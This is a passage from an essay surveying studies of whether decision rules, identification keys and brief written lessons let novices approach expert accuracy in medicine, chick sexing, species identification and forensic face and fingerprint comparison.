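One likely reason is that doctors at the bedside have more information than the rule uses. *Updating the International Early Warning Score with frailty* compared risk scores with the impressions of ambulance crews, nurses and doctors for 774 emergency patients. The scores had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.69 for predicting who would become critically ill within three days, compared with 0.78 for the ambulance crews, 0.83 for the doctors and 0.84 for the nurses. Staff can notice that a patient looks grey or confused even if the score doesn't include it.

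Research on surgeons offers some support. Yang, Mullan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, reviewed 34 studies of how well surgeons predict deaths and complications. Scoring tools generally predicted deaths slightly better than surgeons did, with an average AUC advantage of 0.05 when the tools did better. The largest advantage, 0.13, came from a study of only 30 cases in which the surgeons read case summaries without seeing the patients.

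Extra information does not always help, however. Sanders and colleagues note that in earlier reviews, formulas outperformed clinicians even when the clinicians could collect any information they wanted. Much of that research concerned behaviour, such as how students or parolees would turn out. A look at a breathless patient may reveal much more about the next two days than an interview does about what someone will do in two years. Doctors also tend to learn fairly quickly whether a diagnosis was right, and such feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition.

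If that explanation is right, formulas should gain an advantage as predictions reach further ahead. One study in the review by Yang and colleagues covered 5,099 heart surgery patients. For deaths within 30 days, the surgeons' AUC was 0.73 and the tool's was 0.78. For deaths within a year, the surgeons' AUC fell to 0.61 and the tool's to 0.72. These results fit the explanation but don't test it cleanly, because the surgeons made a single prediction without being told what period it should cover.

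Many of the doctors in the medical studies also had help. In 33 of the 46 comparisons that Sanders and colleagues counted, clinicians recorded their findings on a structured form, which often covered the same items as the rule. The form may have worked as a checklist and made them more accurate than usual. In five more comparisons, the clinicians could see the rule's result before deciding. In only eight did they have neither kind of help. Doctors also absorb popular rules into their ordinary judgment, as Morgenstern suspects has happened with the Ottawa ankle rules. In that case, a tie could mean that the rule had already improved the doctors' judgment.

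Morgenstern argues that researchers who develop a rule have little reason to publish a comparison in which it does worse than experts, so the true record of rules may be even worse than the *Annals* survey suggests. Rules also tend to perform best in the study that introduces them. The San Francisco Syncope Rule, for patients who have fainted, caught 96 to 98% of serious outcomes in its developers' studies, but closer to 90% in three later ones and only 74% in another. To guard against this, Sanders and colleagues accepted only rules tested on new patients, but Yang and colleagues did not require this of some of the surgical tools in their review.

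Dawes's models of judges used only the judges' own cues and still beat the judges, because a formula applies its weights consistently. Morgenstern also argues that rules are bound to do worse than doctors, because developers often start with the signs doctors already use and then discard some. That conclusion is too strong, but the argument is stronger when the discarded signs carry real information, as they seem to in emergency medicine.

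### What a tie means for someone with less training

When a rule is as accurate as an expert, anyone with the same findings can match the expert by following it. The benefit should be greatest for people whose own judgment is poor. In a 2023 study by Marwaha and colleagues, included in the review by Yang and colleagues, consultant surgeons predicted complications with an AUC of 0.72 and trainees with 0.56, not much better than guessing. A risk calculator reached 0.83, so trainees who adopted its predictions would have been more accurate than the consultants.

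The size of that gain is uncertain, because the trainees' true score could range from 0.41 to 0.72. In another study in the same review, junior trainees predicted complications better than consultants did (AUC 0.85 versus 0.76). Surgical trainees are qualified doctors, so neither study shows what someone without medical training could do with a calculator.

A non-expert using a rule would first have to obtain the findings it requires. In 40 of the 46 comparisons in the review by Sanders and colleagues, researchers worked out the rule's answer themselves, usually from what clinicians had recorded. One exception suggests that the result may depend on who fills in the form. Junior and senior doctors separately applied the Wells score for deep vein thrombosis (a clot) to the same 165 patients. The juniors' scores identified 71% of the clots and the seniors' identified 79%. Only 28 patients had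 a clot, so the difference is about two people and could easily be chance. But because the formula is fixed, two doctors could get different scores for the same patient only if they entered different findings.

Some rules include the expert's opinion as an input. The Wells score for pulmonary embolism has an item for whether a clot is the most likely diagnosis, and Morgenstern says that in practice the result almost always depends on that item. This score accounts for nine of the 46 comparisons. When it ties with a doctor, the study is partly comparing the doctor's judgment with itself, and a non-expert using the score would have to guess at the item that matters most.

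It's also unclear when users should overrule a rule. In one study in the review by Yang and colleagues, surgeons predicted deaths more accurately after seeing a tool's estimate, but still less accurately than the tool alone. By contrast, Sanders and colleagues include a study of 830 patients with suspected appendicitis in which the score alone missed 10% of cases, while surgeons who knew its result missed almost none and raised hardly any more false alarms. The surgeons evidently knew something the score left out, and a non-expert who overruled it would lack that knowledge.

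Finally, someone has to recognise that a rule applies. In these studies, a doctor already suspected the disease in most of the patients, and a score for lung clots doesn't help a user who never thinks of a clot. Trials in which nurses apply rules to their own patients test more of these steps, but nurses have clinical training that a novice lacks.

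## Experiments in which novices identify animals with a guide

In most studies of decision rules, a doctor or nurse read the cues before the rule combined them. Experiments on identifying animals test whether novices can read the cues themselves. The best-known experiment is on chick sexing.

### A one-minute lesson in chick sexing

Egg producers want to remove male chicks as early as possible, but the rooster's comb doesn't appear until a month after hatching. A chick sexer therefore opens the vent under the bird's tail and looks at the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead. Professionals are right more than 98% of the time. Five professionals interviewed for *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) estimated that they had needed about ten weeks to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best.

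Biederman, a psychologist, had tried on and off for almost 20 years to see the difference between the sexes in a published set of 18 pictures, without success. The two researchers then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They watched him work and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that male beads bulged outwards, while female beads were flat or curved inwards. They sketched the shapes, and Carlson agreed that these distinguished the sexes. The researchers worked out this description themselves, although some sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy".

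The resulting instruction sheet took about a minute to read. Readers were to find two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of the picture, then look between the ends of the lobes or slightly above them. A male's swelling would look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's would look either flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. The sheet also included two example drawings of each sex and a note that male genitals are usually, but not always, larger.

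Biederman and Shiffrar asked 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chick sexing to sort 18 pictures of chicks, half of them male, by sex. Participants in Santa Cruz then read an instruction sheet and sorted the pictures again in a new order, while those in Buffalo sorted them again without the sheet. Nobody learned their first score before sorting again. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% with the sheet and fell from 59.0% to 54.1% without it. Five professional chick sexers scored 72% on the same pictures.

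The novices' mistakes also became more like the professionals'. The researchers counted how many people in each group identified each picture correctly, then correlated the two groups' counts. The correlation was 0.21 before the lesson and 0.82 afterwards. Two random halves of the professional group correlated at only 0.57. This suggests that the novices had started to use the same cue as the professionals, though with only 18 pictures, the true correlation after the lesson could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.93.

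The report of the experiment has some inconsistencies. The uninstructed group should have had 18 people, half of 36, but the results list 16, and the novices' starting score is given as both 60.5% and 62%. These discrepancies can't explain the main result. Even if two missing people had scored 100% on the second test, the uninstructed group's average would have been only 59%. The researchers also assigned people to groups by campus rather than at random, but the two groups started with almost the same accuracy.

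### How close the novices came to professional accuracy

The novices' final accuracy was 84%, compared with 72% for the professionals, though Biederman and Shiffrar describe the two as comparable. The novices' higher score is a reason to doubt that 72% reflects the professionals' real skill. None of the professionals had seen pictures of chick genitals before, and a poultry scientist had originally chosen these pictures to show rare and difficult types.

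To correct for this, the researchers weighted each picture by how common its type had been in a sample of 10,000 chicks. Expected accuracy then came to 65.3% for novices without the sheet, 89.8% for novices with it and 84.1% for professionals. The share of the gap closed depends on which expert score we use:

| Expert score | Unaided novices | Novices with the sheet | Experts | Share of the gap closed |
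|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the 18 pictures | 60.5% | 84% | 72% | 204% |
| On the pictures, weighted by how common each type is | 65.3% | 89.8% | 84.1% | 130% |
| On live birds at work (novices' weighted picture scores) | 65.3% | 89.8% | 98% | 75% |

The sheet adds about 24 points in every row, but the gap between novices and experts grows from 11.5 points to 18.8 and then to 32.7. Weighting raises the professionals' score by 12 points, largely because they never misjudged the most common types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that the remaining 14 points reflect the lack of a live bird. With a live bird, unlike a picture, an unsure sexer can press and release the vent to see how the bead changes shape. In one picture of a female, the angle made the bead look convex, and all five professionals called it a male, which accounts for about a fifth of their errors.

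The last row is the most relevant to a hatchery, but it compares novices looking at pictures with professionals handling birds. The novices didn't have to open a chick's vent without injuring it, or judge the bead in half a second. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals on the job straight away.

Even 89.8% would have been far too low for paid work. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. At 89.8%, a sexer would have owed the hatchery about $2.67 for every hundred chicks.

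In the experiment, a minute's reading taught novices much of the visual skill needed for common types of chick, which counts against Polanyi's view that people can learn such identification only by practising under a teacher. But it did not teach them to handle the birds or give them the near-perfect accuracy that hatcheries pay for, so the experiment supports less than people often claim.

### Why such a short sheet worked

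Before the lesson, most novices assumed that a prominent bead meant a male. This assumption put them above chance, but it failed when a male's bead was small or a female's was large. The sheet gave them a better cue, the bead's shape, and showed them where to look among the surrounding folds.

Shape works well because people can recognize a bulge from almost any angle. Apparent length and degree of curvature change with the viewpoint, and people judge them slowly and inaccurately. People also need no technical vocabulary to distinguish round from flat or pointed. The nodding and upright flowers that people easily told apart in the study by Wäldchen and colleagues differ in a similarly obvious way.

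The sheet also relied on a single contrast. Biederman and Shiffrar give a similar rule for telling Warsaw Pact tanks from NATO ones: the rear of a Warsaw Pact turret is completely curved. They say a rule that combines separate features, such as "six wheels and a curved hatch cover, or five wheels and a straight one", is extraordinarily difficult to learn. The turret rule fits all seven tanks in their drawing, but they didn't test whether people could use it on other tanks or from other angles.

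None of the professionals remembered seeing simple diagrams during training. They had learned by sexing live birds and having experts check their answers, and they spoke of memorising many "types" of each sex. One said there were 45, while another had heard there were over a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers need this knowledge for unusual birds in which the shape of the bead is unclear. They suggest that an album of such cases would teach it faster than waiting for the birds to turn up, but they didn't test this.

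### Matching pictures of bumblebees

Identifying a bumblebee usually means combining the colours of several body parts with features such as face length, because no single trait separates all the species. Some species look almost identical. The red-tailed bumblebee and the red-shanked carder bee, for example, differ visibly only in the colour of the hairs on their hind legs.

This may help explain why experts and non-experts alike scored below 60% in the matching test by Austen and colleagues. Participants saw 20 pairs of illustrations three times each, with no time limit. In half of the pairs, both illustrations showed the same species. Depending on the group, participants judged 61 to 70% of these pairs correctly, but they often took two different species for the same one and were right on only 43 to 49% of the pairs that did not match.

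The experts gave the same answer all three times more often than the non-experts did, but they weren't significantly more accurate. Across all participants, 27% of decisions were wrong in the same way every time. Experts did better than non-experts on two of the 20 pairs and worse on one. With that many comparisons, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance.

This task tests only one part of using a guide, which is comparing the overall look of two pictures. Participants had no descriptions, arrows or distribution maps, and nobody told them which features mattered. They also compared drawings by different artists, not a drawing with a real bee, so some errors may have come from differences between the drawings. The result can't show how accurately people identify bees with a complete guide, but it does suggest that pictures alone help little when species look alike.

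In later experiments, reported in *Accuracy, error and bias in species identification*, Austen (2018) found that people's actual confusions agreed with one guide's list of 18 easily confused species for only 10 of them. In a separate task, most people who sorted pictures of four unfamiliar species thought there were more than four, presumably because they mistook variation within a species for a difference between species. A guide may therefore need to point out which differences to ignore, and its author may need to watch novices use it to learn which differences mislead them.

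### One bumblebee guide in three formats

Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Designing online species identification tools for biological recording*, tested whether presenting the same information differently would help. They made two interactive versions of a bumblebee charity's field guide, using its pictures and text. One was a decision tree that asked about features in a fixed order, beginning with the easiest. The other was a feature-selection tool in which users could enter any features they were sure of, and the program shaded out species that didn't fit.

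Eighteen master's students with no experience of identifying bumblebees each identified the bees in six photographs, two with each format. The photographs came from a website where volunteers identify bumblebees. More than 80% of the volunteers had agreed with an expert on the three easy photographs, and fewer than half on the three difficult ones. The students averaged 48% accuracy on the easy photographs and 24% on the difficult ones. Both scores are much better than guessing among 22 species, but still poor.

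On the easy photographs, students were significantly more accurate with the feature-selection tool than with the decision tree or the field guide. On the difficult ones, they were significantly more accurate with the decision tree than with the field guide. The format did not significantly affect speed, and students averaged 133 seconds on easy photographs and 157 on difficult ones.

The interactive formats and the field guide didn't differ in speed, and the decision tree had the lowest accuracy of any format on the easy photographs, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the interactive formats beat the field guide on every measure is too strong. Each combination of format and difficulty also had only 18 identifications, so a single answer changes the accuracy by more than five percentage points.

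The students thought aloud, and their comments help explain the errors. With the field guide, they matched colours first and often lost track when they tried to add other features. One rightly suspected a cuckoo bumblebee because of its dusky wings, but then mistook a large face for a long one and chose the garden bumblebee. With the decision tree, students tended to forget their earlier answers. At the last step they often went back to comparing colours, even though the screen described the feature that would have identified the bee.

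The feature-selection tool kept all the students' choices in view. They could skip a feature that was hidden in the photograph, or undo a choice and see whether another feature led to the same species. Sharma and colleagues conclude that this helped the students learn. But the students took no further test without the tools, so we don't know how much they remembered.

### Paper guides, electronic keys and apps

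Other comparisons of paper and electronic aids have given mixed results. Lombard, le Roux and van Wyk (2021) describe three in *Electronic identification keys for species with cryptic morphological characters*. In one, people identified woodland mosses faster and more accurately with a traditional key than with an electronic one. In another, students did better on orchids with an electronic key. In the third, an app worked better than a guidebook for identifying wild flowers but worse than guidebooks for identifying trees in winter.

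The paper on the third study suggests two reasons. There were far fewer tree species, so leafing through a book was quicker. People also found the features of winter trees, such as subtle differences in bud colour, subjective and ambiguous. If the second reason is right, people had trouble reading the cues, and changing the format won't solve that by itself.

Lombard and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested an electronic key to *Thesium*, a group of plants with tiny flowers. Their 22 testers, from amateur botanists to taxonomists, disagreed about whether a plant was a herb, a shrub or something in between. Most also failed to dissect the flowers well enough to see a structure less than 2 mm long. The researchers reduced the woodiness question to two clearly different options and added better photographs. They could do little to make the dissection easier, so they kept that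 question for specialists and made sure other users could identify plants without it.

An electronic key may mainly save time when it uses the same features as a printed one. *TriatoDex, an electronic identification key to the Triatominae* (Gurgel-Gonçalves, Abad-Franch and colleagues, 2021) presents a phone app for identifying the blood-sucking bugs that spread Chagas disease. In a small trial, seven people used both the app and a printed key. Estimated accuracy was 86% with the app and 85% with the printed key, but the app cut the average time per bug from 7.0 minutes to 4.7.

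In *Assessment of expertise in morphological identification of mosquito species*, people who used one electronic key identified 80% of mosquitoes correctly, compared with 69% for those who did not. However, participants chose their own tools, so the more skilled ones may have preferred that key.

Two studies compared how much students learn from books and apps during field trips. *Comparing digital identification guides with traditional guidebooks in a bird field trip* (Vanhöfen, Randler and colleagues, 2024) found no difference in how well 133 college students knew bird species afterwards, although those who had used a book felt more competent. *Effectiveness of mobile apps in teaching field based identification*, a study of 91 undergraduates, also found no difference in their ability to identify birds after three sessions, but the book users were significantly more likely to identify species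 that were new to them. Both studies mainly measured what students learned rather than their accuracy with the guide in hand.

Some apps avoid the user's reading errors by identifying a species from a photograph. Botany One's *Plant ID apps can match expert botanists at species recognition* (2024) reports that plant apps had caught up with expert botanists, possibly in part because earlier tests had marked outdated names as mistakes. But *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* found that, on plants from Alberta, the app Flora Incognita was right 79.2% of the time and iNaturalist 66.5%, both below the range for experts. These apps do the reading as well as the combining, so they are not written aids, and their accuracy doesn't measure how well a novice can follow a description.

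### The same key with and without training

Gurgel-Gonçalves and colleagues also compared trained and untrained users of their app. They sent boxes of pinned bugs from up to 33 species to 27 volunteers in Brazil, 13 of whom had training in classifying these insects. The trained users identified 90.3% of the bugs correctly, and the untrained users 68.6%. Age, job and general training in biology made no clear difference.

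A small difference in reading accuracy could produce most of this gap, because errors add up over a long key. If errors are independent, then over the app's average of 12 steps, the scores would correspond to untrained users reading about 97% of the steps correctly and trained users about 99%. The trained users may also have recognised some species from memory, or noticed when an answer looked wrong. When they made mistakes, they almost always chose another species in the same genus, whereas untrained users sometimes chose a bug that looked nothing like the one in front of them.

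The study didn't test anyone without the app, so it can't show how much of the original gap between novices and experts the app closed. Some of the remaining errors look easy to prevent. At least 27 of the 174 wrong answers named species that don't live in South America. The volunteers didn't know where the bugs had come from, but if they had, they could have used the app's distribution maps to rule those species out.

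The chipmunk study by McKibben and Frey suggests that practice can close much of the gap between novices and experts that remains when novices have a good key. McKibben and Frey began with 17 differences in fur between the two species, then checked which ones misled them when they identified photographs themselves. The underside of the tail often misled them, so they removed it from the key. They also rewrote the descriptions of the belly and back legs and added marked comparison photographs.

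The novices who had scored 93.0% with this key then practised on 672 photographs in two sets, and received the correct answers after each set. They scored 98.8% on a second test. That test used different photographs from the first, and there was no untrained comparison group, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

The key also helped novices recognise when they might be wrong. Even before the practice, all 95 identifications that key users called "very confident" were correct, compared with 91.2% of such identifications by people using published descriptions. Researchers could therefore discard uncertain photographs and keep a nearly error-free set. Developing the key, training the novices and testing them took more than 195 hours for only two species.

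## Experiments on forensic comparison of faces and fingerprints

Forensic examiners decide whether two images have the same source. They might compare a man in a security video with a police photograph, or a smudged print from a window with a suspect's fingerprint. Passport and border staff make the same kind of decision about faces. These decisions are harder than most people expect. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) puts typical error rates for unfamiliar faces at 20 to 30%, for novices and trained staff alike. However, some specialists do much better, and they work from written protocols, so researchers have tested whether novices can use their methods.

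### What the protocols leave to the examiner

The main guidelines for comparing faces come from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, whose members include the FBI, the Australian Passport Office and London's Metropolitan Police. The examiner works through a list of features, such as the ears, nose, mouth, jawline and facial marks, rather than judging the face as a whole. For each feature, the examiner compares its parts, such as the lobe of the ear, and describes characteristics such as shape and thickness. The examiner notes similarities and differences and then gives a conclusion, often on a scale from strong support for "same person" to strong support for "different people".

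Examiners who use the list still have to judge which differences are real. Lighting, expression, age and distance from the camera all change how a face looks, so a nose may look wider in one photograph only because of the lens. Examiners must also decide how much similarity is enough for a match.

Fingerprint examiners follow a sequence called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, describe how it works:

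- In the analysis, the examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and decides whether it holds enough detail to be worth comparing.
- In the comparison, the examiner looks at it beside a clear print from a known person.
- In the evaluation, the examiner concludes that the prints came from the same source, that they came from different sources, or that the evidence is inconclusive.
- In the verification, a second examiner checks the result. US guidelines required this for identifications but left it optional for other conclusions.

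There is no objective standard for how much detail is enough at any of these steps, and critics call the method underspecified. Even finding the details takes judgment. In *Accuracy and reliability of feature selection by Chinese fingerprint examiners* (Liu, Mi and colleagues, 2017), 92 examiners marked the ridge details in a difficult print, and the markings varied significantly between examiners and between repeated attempts by the same examiner.

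Both protocols therefore work more like checklists than decision rules.

### How much better the experts are

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 20 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs to five groups in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. Facial examiners do slow, detailed comparisons that courts may use, while facial reviewers do faster ones to generate leads. Super-recognisers have exceptional natural ability with faces but no formal training. Fingerprint examiners and students were the comparison groups. The table gives each group's AUC for telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

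| Group | People | Median AUC | Share scoring above the top 5% mark for students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | – |

The gap between facial examiners and students exaggerates the difference in skill, because the students took the test in one session, whereas everyone else had three months and could use image software. The fingerprint examiners are a fairer comparison, since they were also forensic professionals and had the same amount of time. They still trailed the facial examiners by 0.17. Phillips and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which facial examiners beat students and motivated volunteers when everyone saw each pair for at most 30 seconds.

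Individual scores varied widely. At least one facial examiner did worse than the median student, and at least one person in every group except the students made no errors. Four face recognition algorithms were tested on the same task, and their AUCs rose from 0.68 for a 2015 algorithm to 0.96 for the best 2017 algorithm, slightly above the median examiner's AUC.

Fingerprint experts have an even clearer advantage over novices. An Australian group showed 37 qualified experts and 37 students pairs of prints and made them choose "match" or "no match". The hardest pairs were prints from different people that a search of a national database had picked out as similar. The experts wrongly called 0.7% of these pairs a match, and the students 55%. The experts also recognised 92% of true matches. They couldn't avoid errors by answering "inconclusive", because the test didn't offer that option.

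In real casework, examiners can decline to reach a conclusion, which makes error rates harder to interpret. Ulery and colleagues, whose team included FBI researchers, had 169 examiners each judge about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Where the crime-scene print was good enough to support an identification, the examiners wrongly matched prints from different people in six of 4,083 comparisons (0.1%). They wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches, and 85% of the examiners made at least one such error. A later study of palm prints, summarised in the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*, also found fewer false matches (0.7%) than false exclusions (9.5%).

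On average, examiners reached a definite conclusion on only 37% of matching pairs, with individual rates from 15% to 64%. One examiner wrongly excluded no matching pairs but identified only 16% of them and correctly excluded only 5% of non-matching pairs. A novice could likewise avoid all errors by answering "inconclusive" every time.

### What happens when novices compare features one by one

The fingerprint studies compare experts with unaided novices, so they don't show how accurate a beginner would be using ACE-V alone. Studies of face comparison have tested the written method itself.

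Towler, White and Kemp (2017) asked people to rate how similar two faces were on 11 features, including ears, scars and blemishes, before deciding whether the faces belonged to the same person. According to Megreya (2018), the ratings improved accuracy on pairs of the same person, but not on pairs of different people.

Facial examiners did the same rating task, and their overall accuracy was 89%, against 78% for novices. The examiners' ratings also predicted the right answer much better. Both groups had the same list of features, so the list can't explain the difference. The examiners were better at cue reading because they got more information from each feature.

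Professional courses teach the same method at greater length. In their 2019 study, Towler and colleagues reviewed 11 courses that police, passport and border agencies use. All of them taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison, and all included practice with feedback. Only one cited any research to support its material. The researchers then tested four of the courses:

| Course | Trainees | Result |
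|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Half a day, face to face | 204 agency staff | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Three days, face to face | 32 police officers and staff | Better on two tests of clear photographs, but not on images typical of casework |

After the three-day course, trainees scored 72% on the casework images, while students given training material already known to be ineffective scored 71%. The trainees' feature ratings also became no more informative, so the course had not taught them to judge features as examiners do. However, the casework images were poor and may not have shown enough detail for the method to help.

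Of the staff who took the half-day course, 93% thought it had made them more accurate, so an agency that relied on their feedback would have kept it.

### Why two features helped more than a long list

In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021) tried a much shorter lesson. The 2017 ratings had shown that ears and facial marks, such as moles and freckles, were the most informative features for examiners. Novices thought these were only moderately useful and relied more on the eyes and face shape. The researchers therefore turned the relevant parts of the professional courses into slides that took about six minutes to read. The slides ranked the features by usefulness, described the parts of the ear and the types of facial mark, and gave worked examples.

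A second group read equally long slides that falsely described the mouth and the shape of the face as most useful. A control group read about resolving conflicts. The researchers assigned people to groups at random and ran the experiment twice, with different people and photographs each time.

| Slides | AUC, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment | Thought it had helped, second experiment |
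|---|---|---|---|
| Ears and facial marks | 0.83 → 0.88 | 81% → 86% | 91% |
| Mouth and face shape | 0.82 → 0.83 | 81% → 74% | 86% |
| Conflict resolution | 0.87 → 0.85 | 79% → 76% | 31% |

Towler and colleagues estimate that the slides gave novices about half of the examiners' advantage. Trained novices gained five percentage points, and examiners led novices by 11 points in the 2017 study, so the slides closed about 45% of the gap. This estimate is rough because nobody tested the examiners and the trained novices on the same photographs. It may also be too low, because the control group's score fell by three points, perhaps from fatigue. If the trained group tired equally, the effect of the slides was about eight points.

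In *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022) found that less than two minutes of the same training also improved the matching of masked faces, a harder task, by about 5%.

A long list may fail because its users give weak features as much weight as strong ones. Suppose two good features each separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs by one standard deviation, nine weak features each separate them by a tenth of that, and all 11 vary independently. Someone who adds up the similarity scores for the two good features would achieve an AUC of 0.84. Including the other nine would lower it to 0.73, because the weak features contribute mostly noise. Dawes found that equal weights work well in the studies he described, where someone had already chosen cues worth including.

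Novices also learned something new from the short list. Many had been overlooking the ears, whereas they were already looking at the eyes, so a reminder about the eyes would have added little. The one-contrast instruction sheet for chicks worked in a similar way. The slides on the mouth and face shape were just as short but made people less accurate in the second experiment, so being short was not enough. The writer also had to know which features mattered, and the researchers learned this by checking experts' ratings against known identities.

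The lesson helped people notice when two faces were different but not when they were the same, the reverse of what Megreya reports for rating all 11 features. One reason may be that a mismatched ear can rule out a match, while a matching ear is much weaker evidence for one. Combining the two methods might help with both kinds of pair, but these studies didn't test that. The lesson also helped less when one of the photographs was of low quality, since details such as moles may not be visible.

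There is some evidence that a similar approach helps both beginners and professionals match fingerprints. *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners* describes a lesson that used examples of diagnostic and less diagnostic features. If examiners can still gain from such a lesson, their existing protocol must leave out something that could be written down.

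### Spotting faces that no camera took

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a lesson of about five minutes could help people recognise artificial faces. The study used 80 real photographs and 80 images made with StyleGAN3, a face-generating program. The lesson showed people six artificial faces and pointed out the flaw in each, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd join between hair and skin. People then judged ten practice faces and learned after each one whether they had been right.

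The researchers tested super-recognisers and ordinary viewers, with different people in the trained and untrained groups. In the table, sensitivity is the distance in standard deviations between people's impressions of fake and real faces. Zero is the score expected from guessing, and a negative value means people found the fake faces more convincing than the real ones.

| | Fakes caught, untrained | Fakes caught, trained | Sensitivity, untrained | Sensitivity, trained |
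|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers | 31% | 51% | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% | 0.02 | 0.74 |

Trained people caught more fakes partly because they were more suspicious and did not share untrained people's tendency to answer "real". But the lesson also raised their sensitivity, so they were better at telling real images from fakes.

The lesson raised ordinary viewers from below chance to about chance, which was also the level of untrained super-recognisers. If those super-recognisers count as the experts, the lesson closed 82% of the gap in sensitivity, but that figure is misleading because neither group did better than guessing. In a second experiment, people saw a real and a fake face side by side and had to pick the fake. Training was associated with a rise in accuracy from 42% to 48% among ordinary viewers and from 54% to 64% among super-recognisers.

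The lesson helped ordinary viewers and super-recognisers by about the same amount, so ordinary viewers who took it didn't catch up with super-recognisers who also took it. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers normally use cues other than visible flaws. If so, the lesson taught super-recognisers something new but didn't describe the cues behind their original advantage.

This aid could also go out of date quickly, because a list of flaws works only while image generators keep producing them. Earlier research found that untrained super-recognisers could detect faces from StyleGAN2, the previous version of the program, at better than chance. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports on images made with ChatGPT and, as its title indicates, even people who knew the face could not reliably tell them from real photographs. Ears and moles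 should remain useful for comparing real people, but the makers of artificial faces have good reason to remove known flaws.

### Talent, practice and protocol

Talent explains some of the skill with faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 97% on a difficult matching test, compared with 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. Seven people are too few to rank super-recognisers against examiners, but both groups can reach high accuracy. Some examiners may also have chosen the job, or got it, because they were already good with faces.

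Facial examiners behave differently from talented amateurs. Turning faces upside down harms examiners' accuracy less than novices', which suggests that examiners rely more on separate features. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that examiners used the whole rating scale and agreed with one another more, while super-recognisers mostly gave very confident answers. Training or working practice probably explains these habits.

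Experience alone does not produce the skill. In one study that Towler and colleagues describe, passport officers who searched for a face among candidates chosen by software erred in more than half of their decisions, the same rate as untrained novices. Several studies of such staff found no improvement with experience. Passport officers make many quick decisions and may seldom find out that they let an impostor through. Examiners spend longer on each case and get comments from senior colleagues, so they come closer to Kahneman and Klein's condition of practice with clear feedback. None of these studies followed trainees for years to see whether mentoring made the difference.

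Practice probably matters more for fingerprints, since students have no everyday experience of comparing them. Examiners also seem to learn things that the protocol doesn't cover. In *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, Thompson and Tangen (2014) added visual noise to prints until experienced examiners said they could no longer make an identification. The noise hid the fine ridge details that examiners are supposed to compare, but 13 experts still judged 87% of pairs correctly, compared with 72% for 30 novices. Experts also outperformed novices when they saw a pair for only two seconds, too briefly for a step-by-step comparison, though they generally did better with more time.

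Thompson and Tangen conclude that a substantial part of skill at matching fingerprints is fast recognition learned from many past examples. That fits Polanyi's view better than the face experiments do. The careful steps may still be useful, because real crime-scene prints can be partial or distorted, and an examiner's quick impression of them may be wrong.

Among the written methods tested on novices, naming the few features that matter produced the biggest gains, while the general instruction to compare everything added little. Even with the better lesson, about half of the examiners' lead remained. On present evidence, the rest comes from some mixture of talent and supervised practice, but nobody has separated their effects.

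### Records, checks and shared mistakes

A protocol can be worth following even if it doesn't make an examiner more accurate. If an examiner writes down that two ears differ at the lobe, a colleague or a defence lawyer's expert can dispute that specific claim, which they can't do when a super-recogniser is simply sure that the faces match. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* argues that to judge how reliable a particular decision is, we need to know whether the examiner followed the method, as well as how often the method fails.

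A common rating scale also lets people combine their judgments. When Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of four randomly chosen facial examiners, the median AUC reached 1.0, meaning no errors on the 20 pairs. Averaging the ratings of ten students produced an AUC of only 0.88, lower than that of a typical examiner working alone. Averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm also produced a median of 1.0.

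Verification gives a second examiner the chance to catch an error. In the study by Ulery and colleagues, no two examiners wrongly matched the same pair of prints, so an independent check would probably have caught all six false matches. The check works best if the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion, since earlier studies found that irrelevant case information can sway examiners.

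Checking is less effective against wrong exclusions. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of all the matching pairs they saw, including those with poor prints. If their errors had been independent, two examiners would both have excluded the same matching pair about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimate that the true figure is higher, at 0.85%, because many examiners make the same error on some pairs. In one case, distortion in the known print led 15 of 18 examiners to exclude a true match, and none of the 18 identified it. A second examiner following the same protocol would most likely have confirmed the mistake.

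## Experiments with diagnostic checklists and image-reading aids

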